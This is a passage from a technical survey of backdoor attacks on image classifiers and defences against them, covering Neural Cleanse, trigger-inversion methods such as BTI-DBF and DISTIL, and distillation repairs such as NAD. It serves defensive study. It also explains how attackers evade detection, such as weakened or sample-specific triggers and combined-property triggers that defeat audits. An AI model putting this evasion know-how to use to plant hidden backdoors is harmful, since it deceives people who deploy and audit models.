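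An attacker can also hide a small trigger from a search. *DF-LoGiT* (2026) describes a backdoor in a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into a grid of patches. The trigger occupies three patches, about 1.5% of the image, and any two of them activate the backdoor. When Neural Cleanse searched for patterns of about that area, it gave the highest index, 3.05, to "pencil sharpener", which was not the target label. The pattern it recovered for that label made the model classify only 0.03% of images as pencil sharpeners. The search may get little guidance towards such a trigger because adding one patch alone has almost no effect.

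Neural Cleanse also relies on the trigger working nearly every time. In *Low-ASR Backdoors* (2026), the method flagged the target label of an ordinary backdoor but missed it after further training had weakened the link between trigger and label. The attacker accepts a less reliable trigger so that the model appears clean.

If one target label has several triggers, a single search may find only one, but Wang and colleagues reduced the success rate of nine separate triggers to below 5% with three rounds of search and repair. If a trigger works only on images from one class, the defender can search every pair of source and target classes, though this takes much more computation. Backdoors aimed at many labels are harder to flag, because small masks are no longer unusual. On the traffic-sign model, the outlier test became unreliable with more than eight infected labels out of 43, although the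 search still recovered the triggers.

Sample-specific triggers such as WaNet's are a more basic problem for the search, which looks for one mask and one pattern that work on all images. *BEAGLE* uses WaNet as one example to show that trigger inversion becomes ineffective when the defender doesn't know the type of attack.

### Small patterns in clean models

A small pattern can cause a model to assign images to a particular class even when nobody has tampered with the model. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, examined 56 models trained on clean data, 40 of them image classifiers. They found 315 patterns or other fixed changes that worked like backdoors, with at least one in every model. One patch of about 22 by 22 pixels, or 0.9% of the image, sent 93.8% of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images to the same class. A planted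 trigger they used for comparison covered 4.6% of the image.

Some classes are probably easier to imitate because a small detail, such as a distinctive texture, identifies them in the training images. Tao and colleagues trace most of these weaknesses to the composition of the training data. The outlier test doesn't show whether a small mask comes from such a shortcut or from an attack.

*CLIP-Inspector* (2026) found the same difficulty in models based on CLIP, a network that matches images with text. Neural Cleanse recovered patterns with success rates above 99% in both clean and backdoored models, so success alone didn't reveal an attack. Mask size was more informative. It averaged about 575 for the target label of a Blended backdoor and 4,896 for WaNet, compared with 9,875 for the class examined in clean models. But even in clean models, that class's mask was about 7,500 smaller than the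 masks it was compared with, so a defender could easily mistake ordinary variation for a backdoor.

Chance can also cause false alarms, especially in models with many classes. If the mask sizes in a clean model followed a normal distribution, each class would have about a 2.3% chance of falling more than two standard deviations below the median. With ten independent classes, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 21%. None of the clean models that Wang and colleagues tested had an index above 2. But in the backdoored YouTube Face model, the test flagged 23 clean classes along with the real target label.

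Wang and colleagues regard these false alarms as useful warnings, because the flagged classes are easier to attack than the rest and repairing them lowered clean accuracy by less than one point. Tao and colleagues argue that a natural weakness is as dangerous as a planted one. This view is reasonable for somebody deciding whether to deploy a model, but it doesn't help an investigator who wants to know whether a supplier planted a backdoor, because a small mask is not evidence of intent.

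### INK's result and its explanation

Liu and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on models backdoored with INK's variance trigger, and the anomaly index stayed close to that of a clean model. They explain that the trigger is sample-specific, so a search for one fixed pattern will have difficulty finding it.

The explanation is incomplete. INK's attacker changes each image differently, but the model only receives the finished image. If high variance activates the backdoor, the source of that variance should not matter. A fixed pattern of black and white pixels also has high variance, so pasting it onto an ordinary image raises the image's variance. A single pattern, if large enough, could therefore activate the backdoor on many images.

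Neural Cleanse missed the trigger in *Checkerboard* even though that trigger is the same on every image, which is also evidence that sample-specificity isn't the full explanation.

### How large a fixed pattern would have to be

The size of a suitable pattern is easy to estimate if the pixels are standardised to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Dividing INK-L's threshold of 160 by the constant of 100 in its formula gives a variance of 1.6. Suppose an image starts with a variance of 1, and an opaque pattern replaces a share q of its pixels, half with +2 and half with −2, which are roughly white and black in standardised CIFAR-10 images.

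The pattern has an average of 0 and an average squared value of 4. If the pixels it leaves uncovered are representative of the image, the new variance is

(1 − q) × 1 + q × 4 = 1 + 3q

Setting this to 1.6 gives q = 0.2, so the pattern must cover 20% of the image, or about 205 of the 1,024 pixels. A 3 by 3 patch covers 9 pixels and would raise the variance only to about 1.03.

These inputs are illustrative. Real images start with different variances, and the network may have learned a boundary that differs from the attacker's threshold. An image with a starting variance of 1.3 needs about 114 pixels, while one that starts at 0.5 needs about 322. Neural Cleanse searches for a pattern that works on more than 99% of images, so the pattern must be large enough to work on nearly all the low-contrast ones. A higher threshold also requires a larger pattern. For example, reaching 2.2 from a starting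 variance of 1 would take 40% of the image.

A faint pattern over the whole image would be even more expensive. With the same mask value m everywhere, and a pattern unrelated to the image, the variance becomes

(1 − m)² × 1 + m² × 4

A mask value of 0.2 lowers the variance to 0.8, because it removes more contrast from the original image than the pattern adds. To reach 1.6, every pixel needs a mask value of 0.6, which gives a total mask size of about 614, three times that of the opaque pattern.

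The attacker avoids this problem by stretching the contrast that each image already has. The mask formula can't do that, because it multiplies the original pixel by 1 − m, which is never greater than 1, so the search can only cover the image's own contrast with new contrast. Liu and colleagues are therefore partly right about sample-specificity, because adapting the change to each image lets the attacker avoid the large pattern that a fixed trigger would need. But the size of that pattern is what keeps the anomaly index low.

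The estimate of 205 pixels is also just above the 196 at which detection began to fail on traffic-sign images of the same size. The comparison is rough, since the models and triggers differ. If anything, detection should fail at a smaller size on a CIFAR-10 model, because it has ten classes instead of 43 and its clean classes may need smaller patterns. A 205-pixel pattern might be large enough to imitate an ordinary airplane, and the "airplane" mask would then be no smaller than in a clean model.

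The network could still have learned a cruder rule than variance, such as reacting to a few very sharp edges. A much smaller pattern might then activate the backdoor, like the compact substitute the search found for the Trojan Square. The low anomaly index suggests that the INK models have no such substitute, or that the search failed to find it.

If size is the main obstacle, Neural Cleanse should do better against natural triggers that occupy a small area. The spatial version of DAR is a good candidate because it relabels images containing a common 4 by 4 corner patch. Pasting that patch into the corner of any image would satisfy the attacker's rule exactly, with a mask of size 16 at most. The search could then find the trigger even though some clean images contain it, unless the model's other classes have similarly small masks.

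To find a trigger based on the contrast of the whole image, a defender would need to search for a different kind of change, such as a contrast stretch. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023) likewise argue in *UNICORN* that earlier searches fail to generalise because they make assumptions about how the attacker constructs the trigger.

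## Can the search be widened beyond small patches?

A defender can search for warps, filters and faint overlays as well as small patches, and several later methods find triggers that Neural Cleanse misses. Some could in principle find a contrast trigger too. However, Neural Cleanse is the only search Liu and colleagues ran on models backdoored with INK, their grey-level variance trigger, so what follows about INK and the newer methods is inference.

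### Why a wider search finds false triggers

Neural Cleanse favours patterns with a small mask. Without that preference, it could find a pattern for almost any class of any model, because even clean networks are vulnerable to adversarial perturbations. These are small changes, calculated from the weights, that push an image into the wrong class. If a search can change every pixel, finding a pattern is therefore not enough to show that the model has a backdoor.

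Sun and Kolter (2023), in *Single Image Backdoor Inversion via Robust Smoothed Classifiers*, reduce this problem by adding noise. Their method, SmoothInv, starts from one clean image and looks for a change of limited total size that raises the probability of a chosen class. At each step it averages the model's predictions over 40 copies of the image, each with different random noise. The noise tends to disrupt adversarial perturbations, which depend on exact pixel values, but a planted patch usually keeps working.

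Sun and Kolter tested SmoothInv on four models whose triggers ranged from a single pixel to a polygon of about 1,100 pixels. When they searched for the correct target label, the recovered patterns had average success rates of 88.0% to 99.5%. The same search without the noise reached 36.0% to 84.9%, and Neural Cleanse, also restricted to one image, reached at most 16.0%. The SmoothInv figures are somewhat optimistic because Sun and Kolter kept the best result from several settings for each starting image.

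To identify the target label, SmoothInv adds the pattern found on one image to other images. Patterns for the target label still work on those images, and patterns for other classes mostly don't. Sun and Kolter say the method doesn't extend to warps or photo filters.

A contrast trigger would probably fail this transfer test. The larger of the two size limits allows an average change of about 6.6 grey levels per pixel on a 224 by 224 image. If the image's standard deviation is 60, that is enough to stretch its contrast by 11%, which raises the variance by 23%. But the stretch follows the light and dark areas of that particular image. The same pattern would add only its own variance of about 43 to an unrelated image with the same variance of 3,600, an increase of roughly 1%. The search could find the trigger on an image just below the threshold, but the trigger would then fail the transfer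 test.

### Searching the model's features

Another approach is to look for the trigger's effect inside the network. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, observed that a trigger makes the network assign the same label to pictures of very different objects. They reasoned that some of the network's features must take similar values on all triggered images, whatever else the images show. Plots of six backdoored CIFAR-10 models supported this.

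Their method, FeatureRE, applies the mask formula from Neural Cleanse to features instead of pixels:

a′ = (1 − m) × a + m × t

Here a is a feature's value on a clean image, t is its average value on triggered images, and the mask m indicates whether the feature belongs to the backdoor. The defender has no triggered images, so FeatureRE trains a second network to produce them from clean ones. FeatureRE searches for a network and a mask that together make the classifier output the target label.

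To keep the result meaningful, FeatureRE requires the altered image to stay close to the original, the masked features to vary little from one altered image to another, and the mask to be small. It reports a backdoor if the recovered features produce the target label more than 80% of the time. To repair the model, it reverses the sign of the masked features.

Wang and colleagues tested FeatureRE on MNIST, GTSRB, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, against attacks including BadNets, WaNet and a photo filter. It correctly classified 93% of models as clean or backdoored. Repair with ten clean images per class reduced attack success to 0.26% on average and left clean accuracy nearly unchanged.

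The image-altering network could learn to stretch contrast, and the filter attack shows that FeatureRE can handle some changes to the whole image. But FeatureRE assumes that backdoor features are independent of the features that identify objects. Stretching contrast strengthens edges, which networks partly rely on to recognise objects, so both kinds of feature would probably change together. Reversing the sign of features that respond to contrast could then reduce clean accuracy.

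### Learning which space to search

*UNICORN*, by Wang and colleagues, treats every trigger as a replacement of part of the image, provided the defender describes the image in the right way:

x′ = φ⁻¹((1 − m) × φ(x) + m × t)

The function φ converts the image into another representation, and φ⁻¹ converts it back. If φ leaves the image unchanged, the formula is the same as Neural Cleanse's. If φ splits the image into frequencies, the mask can select a frequency instead of a patch. UNICORN learns φ along with the mask and the pattern.

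This definition covers a contrast trigger exactly. The four grey values 85, 85, 115 and 115 have an average of 100 and a spread of 15. Subtracting the average and dividing by the spread leaves the pattern −1, −1, +1, +1. Replacing the spread with 30 and converting back to grey values gives 70, 70, 130 and 130. The mask has to select only one number, the spread, whereas the mask for a fixed pattern of pixels might have to cover a fifth of the image. Training might not find this description, however, because many other choices of φ could also change the label.

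Reese and colleagues report that UNICORN's recovered triggers succeeded 95.6% of the time on average, over eight attacks and nine network designs on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The search therefore usually finds a working trigger, but this success rate doesn't measure how often it would also find one in a clean model. UNICORN tries to exclude such triggers by requiring the trigger to act on separate internal features, so it has the same weakness as FeatureRE when clean images use those features too.

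### Setting aside the features that clean images need

FeatureRE and UNICORN have to guess what a backdoor looks like inside the network. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable and Efficient Backdoor Trigger Inversion via Decoupling Benign Features*, start instead from what the defender has, which is clean images with correct labels. Their method, BTI-DBF, works as follows:

1. Divide the model into its earlier layers, which turn an image x into features S(x), and its final layers H, which turn the features into a label.
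2. Give each feature a mask value m between 0 and 1. Over the clean images, with true labels y, find the mask that minimises

   ℓ(H(S(x) × m), y) − ℓ(H(S(x) × (1 − m)), y)

   where ℓ is the classification loss. The selected features should be enough to classify the images, and the remaining ones should give wrong answers.
3. Train a generator G that alters images so as to minimise

   |(S(x) − S(G(x))) × m| − |(S(x) − S(G(x))) × (1 − m)|

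   while keeping G(x) within a set distance of x.
4. Classify the altered images. The most common label is the suspected target label.

Suppose an image has four features with values 5, 3, 0 and 1, and the mask selects the first two. An alteration that changes them to 5, 3, 4 and 1 scores 0 − 4 = −4. One that changes them to 2, 3, 4 and 1 scores 3 − 4 = −1, because it also disturbs a feature the model needs. The generator therefore favours the first alteration, which has the lower score.

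One search covers all the classes, so BTI-DBF took about 60 seconds on CIFAR-10. UNICORN took more than 20 times as long, and the fastest of the older methods tested took more than three times as long. Xu and colleagues gave each method 5% of the clean training images, or 2,500 for CIFAR-10, and counted how often it identified the correct target label over 50 trials. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time. The input-aware attack generates a different trigger for each image, and the BPP attack reduces the number of colour levels.

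| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Neural Cleanse | FeatureRE | UNICORN | BTI-DBF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100 | 82 | 100 | 100 |
| Blended | 100 | 92 | 96 | 100 |
| Label-consistent | 100 | 88 | 100 | 100 |
| WaNet | 16 | 18 | 86 | 100 |
| Input-aware | 18 | 22 | 18 | 100 |
| BPP | 16 | 16 | 34 | 98 |

The results Xu and colleagues got with FeatureRE are hard to reconcile with those in its own paper. In their repair tests, FeatureRE reduced WaNet's success rate to 0.02%, even though it had rarely identified WaNet's target label, but it left BadNets at 35.4% and BPP at 100%. This suggests that its performance depends heavily on its settings or on the particular model.

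BTI-DBF depends heavily on its first stage, without which it identified WaNet's target label in only 24% of trials. BTI-DBF also works best on the features just before the final layers. When Xu and colleagues used earlier layers, it identified the input-aware attack's target label in at most 32% of trials.

To repair the model, BTI-DBF retrains it on the altered images with their true labels, then repeats the search and the retraining. On CIFAR-10, GTSRB and a 100-class subset of ImageNet, this brought every attack's success rate below 10% and reduced clean accuracy by less than five points. After only one round, BadNets still succeeded 21.5% of the time on CIFAR-10. The defender can also use the generator to train a purifier that reverses the generator's alterations. This also kept every attack's success rate below 10%, but reduced clean accuracy by up to 5.4 points.

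The label-naming tests used only backdoored models. On a clean model, the altered images would also have a most common label, so finding one doesn't prove that the model is backdoored. This matters less to a defender who plans to repair the model anyway.

It is unclear whether BTI-DBF would separate contrast from the features needed to classify clean images. With INK, the trusted images might help, because about 1% of them, or 25 of the 2,500, would carry the trigger along with their true labels. Features that push those images towards the wrong label would raise the first term of the mask formula, which favours leaving them out. But if moderate contrast also helps the model to recognise ordinary objects, the other 2,475 images would favour keeping those features in.

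Xu and colleagues tested one attack on this separation. They retrained a BadNets model so that its backdoor features could also classify clean images, and the repair still reduced attack success to 0.8%. This result is encouraging, although the trigger was an artificial patch that the clean images didn't contain.

### Letting a diffusion model propose triggers

In 2025, Mirzaei, Taghavi and colleagues, in *DISTIL*, restricted the search by having a diffusion model draw the candidate triggers. A diffusion model has learned from real pictures, so it should be less likely than a free search over pixels to produce adversarial noise. For each pair of source and target classes, DISTIL works as follows:

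1. Start from a picture x of pure noise.
2. Use the classifier's weights to calculate which change to x would most increase log(f(target | x) / f(source | x)), where f is the probability of a class. This change is the gradient g.
3. Shift the diffusion model's next denoising step in that direction. If the model would normally centre the step on μ, the new centre is

   μ + Σ × g + λ × η

   where Σ is the step's own variance, η is fresh random noise and λ sets its strength. The extra noise disrupts adversarial perturbations.
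4. Repeat for 50 steps. Accept the finished picture δ if the classifier gives it at least a 95% probability of being the target class. Otherwise start again, up to five times.
5. Add δ to clean images of the source class and calculate the average of f(target | x + δ) − f(source | x + δ).

The model's score is the highest average over all the pairs. For example, if the altered images for that pair get an average probability of 0.90 for the target and 0.05 for the source, the score is 0.85. Mirzaei and colleagues expect a planted trigger to transfer to other images much better than a natural shortcut in a clean model does.

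DISTIL generates triggers without clean images, but its last step and repair both use some. Mirzaei and colleagues tested it on a mix of clean models and models backdoored with 11 attacks, and on models from the TrojAI competition. The table gives the percentage of models that each method classified correctly as clean or backdoored. The Low Frequency attack adds a smooth pattern to the whole image.

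| Models tested | Neural Cleanse | SmoothInv | UNICORN | BTI-DBF | DISTIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, BadNets | 76.4 | 86.3 | 82.9 | 84.0 | 94.9 |
| CIFAR-10, Blended | 65.2 | 84.9 | 78.2 | 85.7 | 93.4 |
| CIFAR-10, Low Frequency | 68.3 | 81.6 | 74.0 | 83.3 | 91.0 |
| CIFAR-10, WaNet | 63.7 | 68.9 | 65.3 | 86.8 | 84.4 |
| TrojAI, round 0 | 75.1 | 78.2 | 72.4 | 82.5 | 83.1 |
| TrojAI, round 11 | 52.9 | 59.3 | 48.6 | 54.3 | 80.4 |

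A wider search is not always better. K-Arm searches for patches more efficiently than Neural Cleanse does. In TrojAI's round 0, where most of the triggers were patches, it reached 91.3%, ahead of DISTIL's 83.1%. By round 11, which was harder, K-Arm had fallen to 61.7%.

The diffusion model accounts for much of DISTIL's advantage. In a version of the method that also used clean images during the search, accuracy averaged 83.7% over six TrojAI rounds. Searching over pixels directly, with everything else unchanged, reduced the average to 65.9%. Leaving out the extra noise lowered the standard version's accuracy by about three percentage points.

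Repair with DISTIL's triggers reduced attack success on CIFAR-10 to 8.6% on average over ten attacks, while clean accuracy fell by about two points.

The computation needed depends mainly on the number of class pairs. Ten classes give 90 pairs, and GTSRB's 43 classes give 1,806, each needing at least 50 denoising steps. A faster version tries only the most dissimilar source class for each target. Mirzaei and colleagues say it doesn't sacrifice accuracy, but their results show a drop from about 81.5% to 77.5% over the six rounds.

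DISTIL could draw a high-contrast picture, and its transfer test suits a variance trigger better than SmoothInv's does. The test adds a whole picture to a clean image instead of a faint pattern. Adding a picture with a variance of 1,200 to an unrelated clean image with a variance of 400 gives a variance of 1,600, unless many pixels reach the limits of the brightness scale. That would activate a backdoor with a threshold of 1,000. The method requires the trigger to transfer strongly, but not to be rare in clean data. However, a search for "airplane" may simply draw an airplane. The score would then reflect how well that picture transfers, and might be no higher than for a clean model.

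### Searching from a list of known trigger types

*DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the defender can't inspect the weights and has only a few clean images. It begins with templates for known kinds of trigger, such as patches, overlays, filters and warps. The search can vary each template's settings, such as a patch's position, size and colours.

The search starts with a random trigger, changes it slightly and tests the new version on 32 clean images. It keeps any improvement. Early on, it also keeps some changes that make the trigger worse, which helps it to escape from dead ends. The ordinary attack success rate would be a poor guide, because most small improvements don't yet change any labels. DeBackdoor therefore uses a smoother score, the average of

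1 / (1 + e^(−λd))

where d is the target's probability minus that of the most likely other class, and λ sets how sharply the score rises. With λ = 10, an improvement in d from −0.10 to −0.05 raises the score from 0.27 to 0.38, although the label stays the same.

DeBackdoor perfectly separated clean models from those with WaNet or LIRA backdoors on CIFAR-10, GTSRB and MNIST. It also detected every CIFAR-10 model backdoored with a vintage-photo filter, without false alarms, while Neural Cleanse detected 13% of them. These results partly reflect what the defender knew about the attacks. For WaNet, the template used the attack's own warping formula and the range of grid sizes from the WaNet paper.

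Searching one class took about a minute or less on a data-centre graphics card. It can still be expensive for someone who pays per prediction, because 10,000 steps with 32 images each require 320,000 predictions per class. The search also requires the prediction service to return probabilities.

Popovic and colleagues limit how much a trigger can change the image, because with a loose limit they find effective triggers in clean models too. In tests on handwritten digits, patches of up to 10 by 10 pixels could change the digit itself, and every wrongly named target label was "8", presumably because other digits are easy to turn into an 8.

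DeBackdoor was also tested on a natural trigger. The attacker had trained a model to give pictures of rams in green meadows a false label, while other pictures of rams kept the correct one. DeBackdoor detected all the backdoored models with no false alarms, and Neural Cleanse detected none. This is the best evidence that a search can find a trigger that clean images contain. However, one overlay can easily imitate a green background in many pictures, whereas a contrast stretch has to follow each picture's own light and dark areas.

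The tested filter may have changed contrast as well as colour, but a defender looking for INK would do better to add a contrast template. The template would need only one setting, the amount of contrast, so the defender could try every value.

### Varying simple statistics directly

This suggests a cheap audit, which needs only labels and a few hundred trusted images:

1. Set every image to the same contrast, using the formula for per-image normalisation, and classify the results. Repeat at about ten levels from low to high.
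2. Do the same for brightness, saturation (the strength of the colours) and low-frequency content.
3. At each level, calculate what share of the images from other classes receives each label.
4. Look for a level at which one class suddenly gains many images, and compare it with the same test on a model known to be clean, if one is available.

INK-L's threshold corresponds to a variance of 1.6 when the pixels are standardised. Setting every image's standard deviation to 1.2 gives a variance of 1.44, and setting it to 1.3 gives 1.69. If the network has learned the attacker's threshold accurately, few images should receive the target label at a standard deviation of 1.2, and nearly all should at 1.3.

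With 500 images, ten levels and four properties, the audit takes 20,000 predictions, a sixteenth of what DeBackdoor needs for one class. Of the methods above, DeBackdoor's filter search is the most similar to the audit. TeCo and SCALE-UP also vary simple properties of images, but they test one incoming image instead of the whole model.

Predictions can gather in one class even without a backdoor. At zero contrast, every image is a plain grey rectangle, so any model gives the same label to all images of the same brightness. Mild changes therefore provide the most useful evidence. In tests by Li and colleagues, random contrast changes of up to 40% lowered clean accuracy by less than one percentage point, so a sudden shift towards one label within that range would be suspicious. The range includes the 30% stretch needed to raise an image's variance from 1 to 1.69.

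The audit would miss a trigger that depends on one region, such as Rong and colleagues' corner score, or on an object, such as a pair of jeans. It could also miss backdoors that work only on certain source classes, unless the defender examines each one separately. Edited images may also activate a backdoor less reliably than natural ones, as Rong and colleagues found with one of their models.

An attacker who expects the audit could require two properties at once, such as high contrast and low saturation. Testing every combination of the four properties at ten levels each would take 10,000 settings, or five million predictions with 500 images. Testing the properties in pairs would take 600 settings and 300,000 predictions, slightly fewer than DeBackdoor uses for a single class.

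## How does distillation remove a backdoor?

Distillation trains one model to imitate another on images that the defender trusts. If none of those images contains the trigger, nothing in the training teaches the new model to respond to it. Distillation works well against patches, overlays and warps, but it can reduce accuracy a lot when trusted images are scarce.

Two different defences share the name. In one, the suspect model teaches a new model that starts from random weights. In the other, a fine-tuned copy of the suspect model teaches the suspect model itself. (Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further, usually on a small set of images.)

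### Learning from softened probabilities

*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) describes distillation as a way to transfer what a large network, the teacher, has learned to a small one, the student. The student trains on the probabilities the teacher gives to every class, which contain more information than a label. A label identifies a picture as a car, while the probabilities may also show that it looks more like a truck than a cat.

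A confident teacher gives almost all the probability to one class, which hides such similarities. Dividing the network's raw scores z₁, z₂, … by a number T, called the temperature, spreads the probability more evenly. The probability of class i becomes

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) / (e^(z₁/T) + e^(z₂/T) + …)

Suppose the teacher's scores are 4 for "car", 1 for "truck" and 0 for "cat". At a temperature of 1, the probabilities are about 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02. At a temperature of 4, they are about 0.54, 0.26 and 0.20. "Truck" and "cat" now make up almost half the total, so the student has to match them too.

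The student usually learns from the true labels as well. Wang and Zhao (2025), in *BackWeak*, give the standard loss as

(1 − α) × CE + α × T² × KL

CE is the cross-entropy between the student's ordinary probabilities and the true label. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the student's softened probabilities are from the teacher's. The mixing weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the teacher counts. The factor T² compensates for softening, which weakens the teacher's effect on the student's weights by about the same factor.

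If the student's scores for the car are 2, 1 and 0, it gives "car" an ordinary probability of 0.67, so CE is 0.41. Its softened probabilities at a temperature of 4 are 0.42, 0.33 and 0.25, which gives a KL of 0.031. Multiplying the KL by 16 raises it to 0.50, and with α at 0.5 the loss is 0.45. Without the factor of 16, the KL term would add less than 0.02 to the loss, so the teacher would have little influence.

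### A new student that never sees the trigger

The defender records the suspect model's output probabilities for each trusted image, trains a new network to match both these probabilities and the true labels, and then discards the suspect model. Yoshida and Fujino (2020) were early advocates of distillation as a defence, in *Countermeasure against Backdoor Attack on Neural Networks Utilizing Knowledge Distillation*.

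Because the suspect model behaves normally on images without the trigger, the student copies only its normal behaviour. The student may still misclassify some triggered images, as any classifier might, so the measured attack success rate may be above zero.

The student has to start from random weights. If it started as a copy of the suspect model, it would already match the teacher on every image, so the teacher's part of the loss would be zero from the start and would do nothing to remove the backdoor. The defender doesn't need the suspect model's weights, because a prediction service that returns probabilities would be enough.

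Liu and colleagues report that existing attacks succeeded 1.4% of the time on average after distillation on trusted data. Their own variance trigger survived distillation because the trusted photographs contain it. Wang and Zhao designed a backdoor that survives even when the trusted photographs don't contain its trigger.

The defence therefore relies on the teacher behaving normally on the trusted images, and on having enough of them to train a network from scratch. Making up a shortage with synthetic images is risky. *Revisiting Data-Free Knowledge Distillation with Poisoned Teachers* warns that distillation on synthetic data may transfer the backdoor.

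### Repairing the suspect model with its own copy

Li, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Attention Distillation*, designed a method, NAD, for defenders with only a small trusted dataset. It keeps the suspect model and repairs it, so the suspect model is the student:

1. Copy the suspect model and fine-tune the copy on the trusted images. This copy is the teacher, and its weights no longer change.
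2. Run the trusted images through both models and compare where their inner layers respond most strongly.
3. Train the suspect model to classify the images correctly while matching the teacher's pattern of responses.

An inner layer of an image classifier produces many grids of numbers, called channels. Each channel shows how strongly a particular feature appears at each position in the image. NAD combines a layer's channels F₁, F₂, … into one attention map by squaring the values and adding them up at each position:

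A = F₁² + F₂² + …

Squaring gives the strongest responses more weight. NAD then divides each map by its overall length |A|, the square root of the sum of its squared values, so that only the pattern matters. The loss for one layer is the distance between the teacher's map and the student's:

| A(teacher)/|A(teacher)| − A(student)/|A(student)| |

The full training loss is the ordinary classification loss plus β times the sum of these distances over several layers, where β sets the strength of the attention part.

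Suppose a layer has two channels and two positions, the object and a corner. On a clean image, the student's first channel has a value of 3 at the object, and its second has a value of 2 in the corner, where the attacker would put the trigger. All other values are 0. The attention map is 9 and 4, which becomes 0.91 and 0.41 after scaling. If the teacher's corner value is 1, its map is 9 and 1, or 0.99 and 0.11 after scaling. The distance between the scaled maps is 0.31, and the student can reduce it by responding less to the corner.

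Li and colleagues give two reasons why matching attention maps should weaken a backdoor. The trigger's effect may be scattered over many channels, and an attention map gathers it in one place. The map also includes neurons that respond mainly to the trigger, so training can correct them even though clean images barely activate them. In a test on BadNets, matching the channels separately left an attack success rate of 98.4%, while matching attention maps reduced it to 3.8%.

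However, training can't directly correct a neuron whose activation F is zero on all clean images, because the derivative of F² is 2F, which is then also zero. The neuron's output changes only if training alters the layers before it. NAD therefore works best if the backdoor neurons respond at least slightly to clean images.

### NAD's results

Li and colleagues gave each defence 5% of the clean training images, which is 2,500 for CIFAR-10. They tested Refool on GTSRB and the other attacks on CIFAR-10. The clean-label attack here uses a patch, and SIG uses stripes. The table shows attack success rates in per cent.

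| Attack | No defence | Fine-tuning alone | NAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100 | 17.2 | 4.8 |
| Trojan | 100 | 71.8 | 19.6 |
| Blended | 100 | 36.6 | 4.0 |
| Clean-label | 99.2 | 75.1 | 9.2 |
| SIG | 99.9 | 9.2 | 2.5 |
| Refool | 95.2 | 14.4 | 3.2 |
| Average | 99.0 | 37.4 | 7.2 |

Average clean accuracy fell from 83.5% to 80.8% with NAD and to 80.6% with fine-tuning alone, so the attention loss made the model much safer without reducing accuracy further.

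In one case, the clean-label attack, NAD also did better than retraining on images that carried the attacker's own trigger and correct labels. The attack success rate was 9.2% after NAD and 25.2% after retraining. Moving the BadNets patch to the centre of the image, where most CIFAR-10 objects are, made fine-tuning nearly useless. The attack still succeeded 90.8% of the time after fine-tuning, compared with 5.8% after NAD.

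Fine-tuning alone left much of the Trojan and clean-label backdoors in place, so NAD's teacher is probably still partly backdoored. Li and colleagues suggest that the student can end up cleaner than the teacher because the effects of fine-tuning and distillation accumulate. But if training continues too long, the student starts to copy the teacher's remaining faults, so Li and colleagues recommend stopping when clean accuracy no longer improves, after about five passes through the data. Repeating the procedure didn't help, and sometimes raised the attack success rate slightly.

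They also tried a teacher trained from scratch on the trusted images. It worked better against the Trojan attack, but the repaired models were less accurate. In tests with BadNets, these teachers were only 61% to 65% accurate, and their students reached 75% to 79%.

Li and colleagues chose a different β for each attack, which weakens their main results because a defender doesn't know the attack. They suggest that a defender raise β until clean accuracy falls to the lowest acceptable level. With β set much too high, at 50,000, the model lost more than half its accuracy.

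### Matching the relations between layers

NAD compares each layer of the student only with the same layer of the teacher. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Eliminating Backdoor Triggers for Deep Neural Networks Using Attention Relation Graph Distillation*, also compare how the layers relate to one another. Their method, ARGD, adds three terms to the classification loss:

- The node loss compares attention maps at the same layer, as NAD does.
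- The edge loss measures the distance between every pair of maps within each model, then compares the teacher's distances with the student's.
- The embedding loss compares each student map with all the teacher's maps, giving more weight to pairs that a small trained component finds similar.

In one example, the relations between the maps of different groups of layers were closer to the teacher's after ARGD than after NAD. For the first two groups, the value was 0.890 in the teacher, 0.913 after ARGD and 0.984 after NAD. For the last two groups, the values were 0.873, 0.794 and 0.734.

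With 5% clean data on CIFAR-10, ARGD reduced average attack success from 87.5% to 2.4% over the same six types of attack, while clean accuracy fell from 81.7% to 80.4%. Its worst result was 5.3% attack success, on the clean-label attack. Average attack success was 5.7% with the node loss alone. Adding the edge loss reduced it to 3.0%, and adding the third loss reduced it to 2.4%.

ARGD's tests were easier than NAD's. The clean-label attack succeeded only 45.9% of the time before any defence, compared with 99.2% in the NAD tests. Fine-tuning alone reduced the average success rate to 6.3%, perhaps partly because Xia and colleagues fine-tuned for an extra ten passes. ARGD therefore had much less left to remove, though it was still the best method they tried.

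Like NAD, it relies on fine-tuning to produce a teacher whose responses to clean images are a good model to follow.

### Using the network's own layers as the teacher

Self-attention distillation uses no separate teacher. *NT-ML* (Huo and Wolter, 2025) describes SAGE, a 2023 method that trains a network's deep layers to match the attention maps of its own shallow layers. The idea is that the deep layers focus on fine details, including subtle triggers.

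SAGE relies on the shallow layers being a better guide than the deep ones, which may not always be true. When Li and colleagues plotted backdoored models' attention maps for triggered images, all three groups of layers, including the shallowest, concentrated on the trigger. But SAGE trains on clean images, where the difference between shallow and deep layers may still be useful, so these maps are a reason for caution but don't refute the method.

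*From Toxic to Trustworthy* combines self-attention distillation with semi-supervised learning, which can use images without trusting their labels. The defender can therefore train on the large poisoned dataset as well as the small trusted one. The paper reports that attack success fell from 97% to 1% and accuracy improved by 4% on average. A defender who has only the finished model couldn't use the semi-supervised part of the method, because it needs the poisoned training data.

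### Removing the label that the attacker supplied

Huo and Wolter's method, NT-ML, is for a defender who trains the model but can't trust the data. It relies on the fact that a backdoored model often still recognises the object in a triggered image, even though the trigger determines the output. In one model backdoored with BadNets, the true class was among the top two predictions for over 80% of triggered images.

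NT-ML works as follows:

1. Train a standard model on the untrusted data. It will learn the backdoor.
2. Train a corrected model on the standard model's probabilities, after removing the class given by each image's label and rescaling the rest.
3. Train both models together on trusted images. The corrected model imitates the standard model's probabilities, which are more accurate, and the standard model imitates the corrected model's inner features, which the backdoor affects less. Keep the corrected model.

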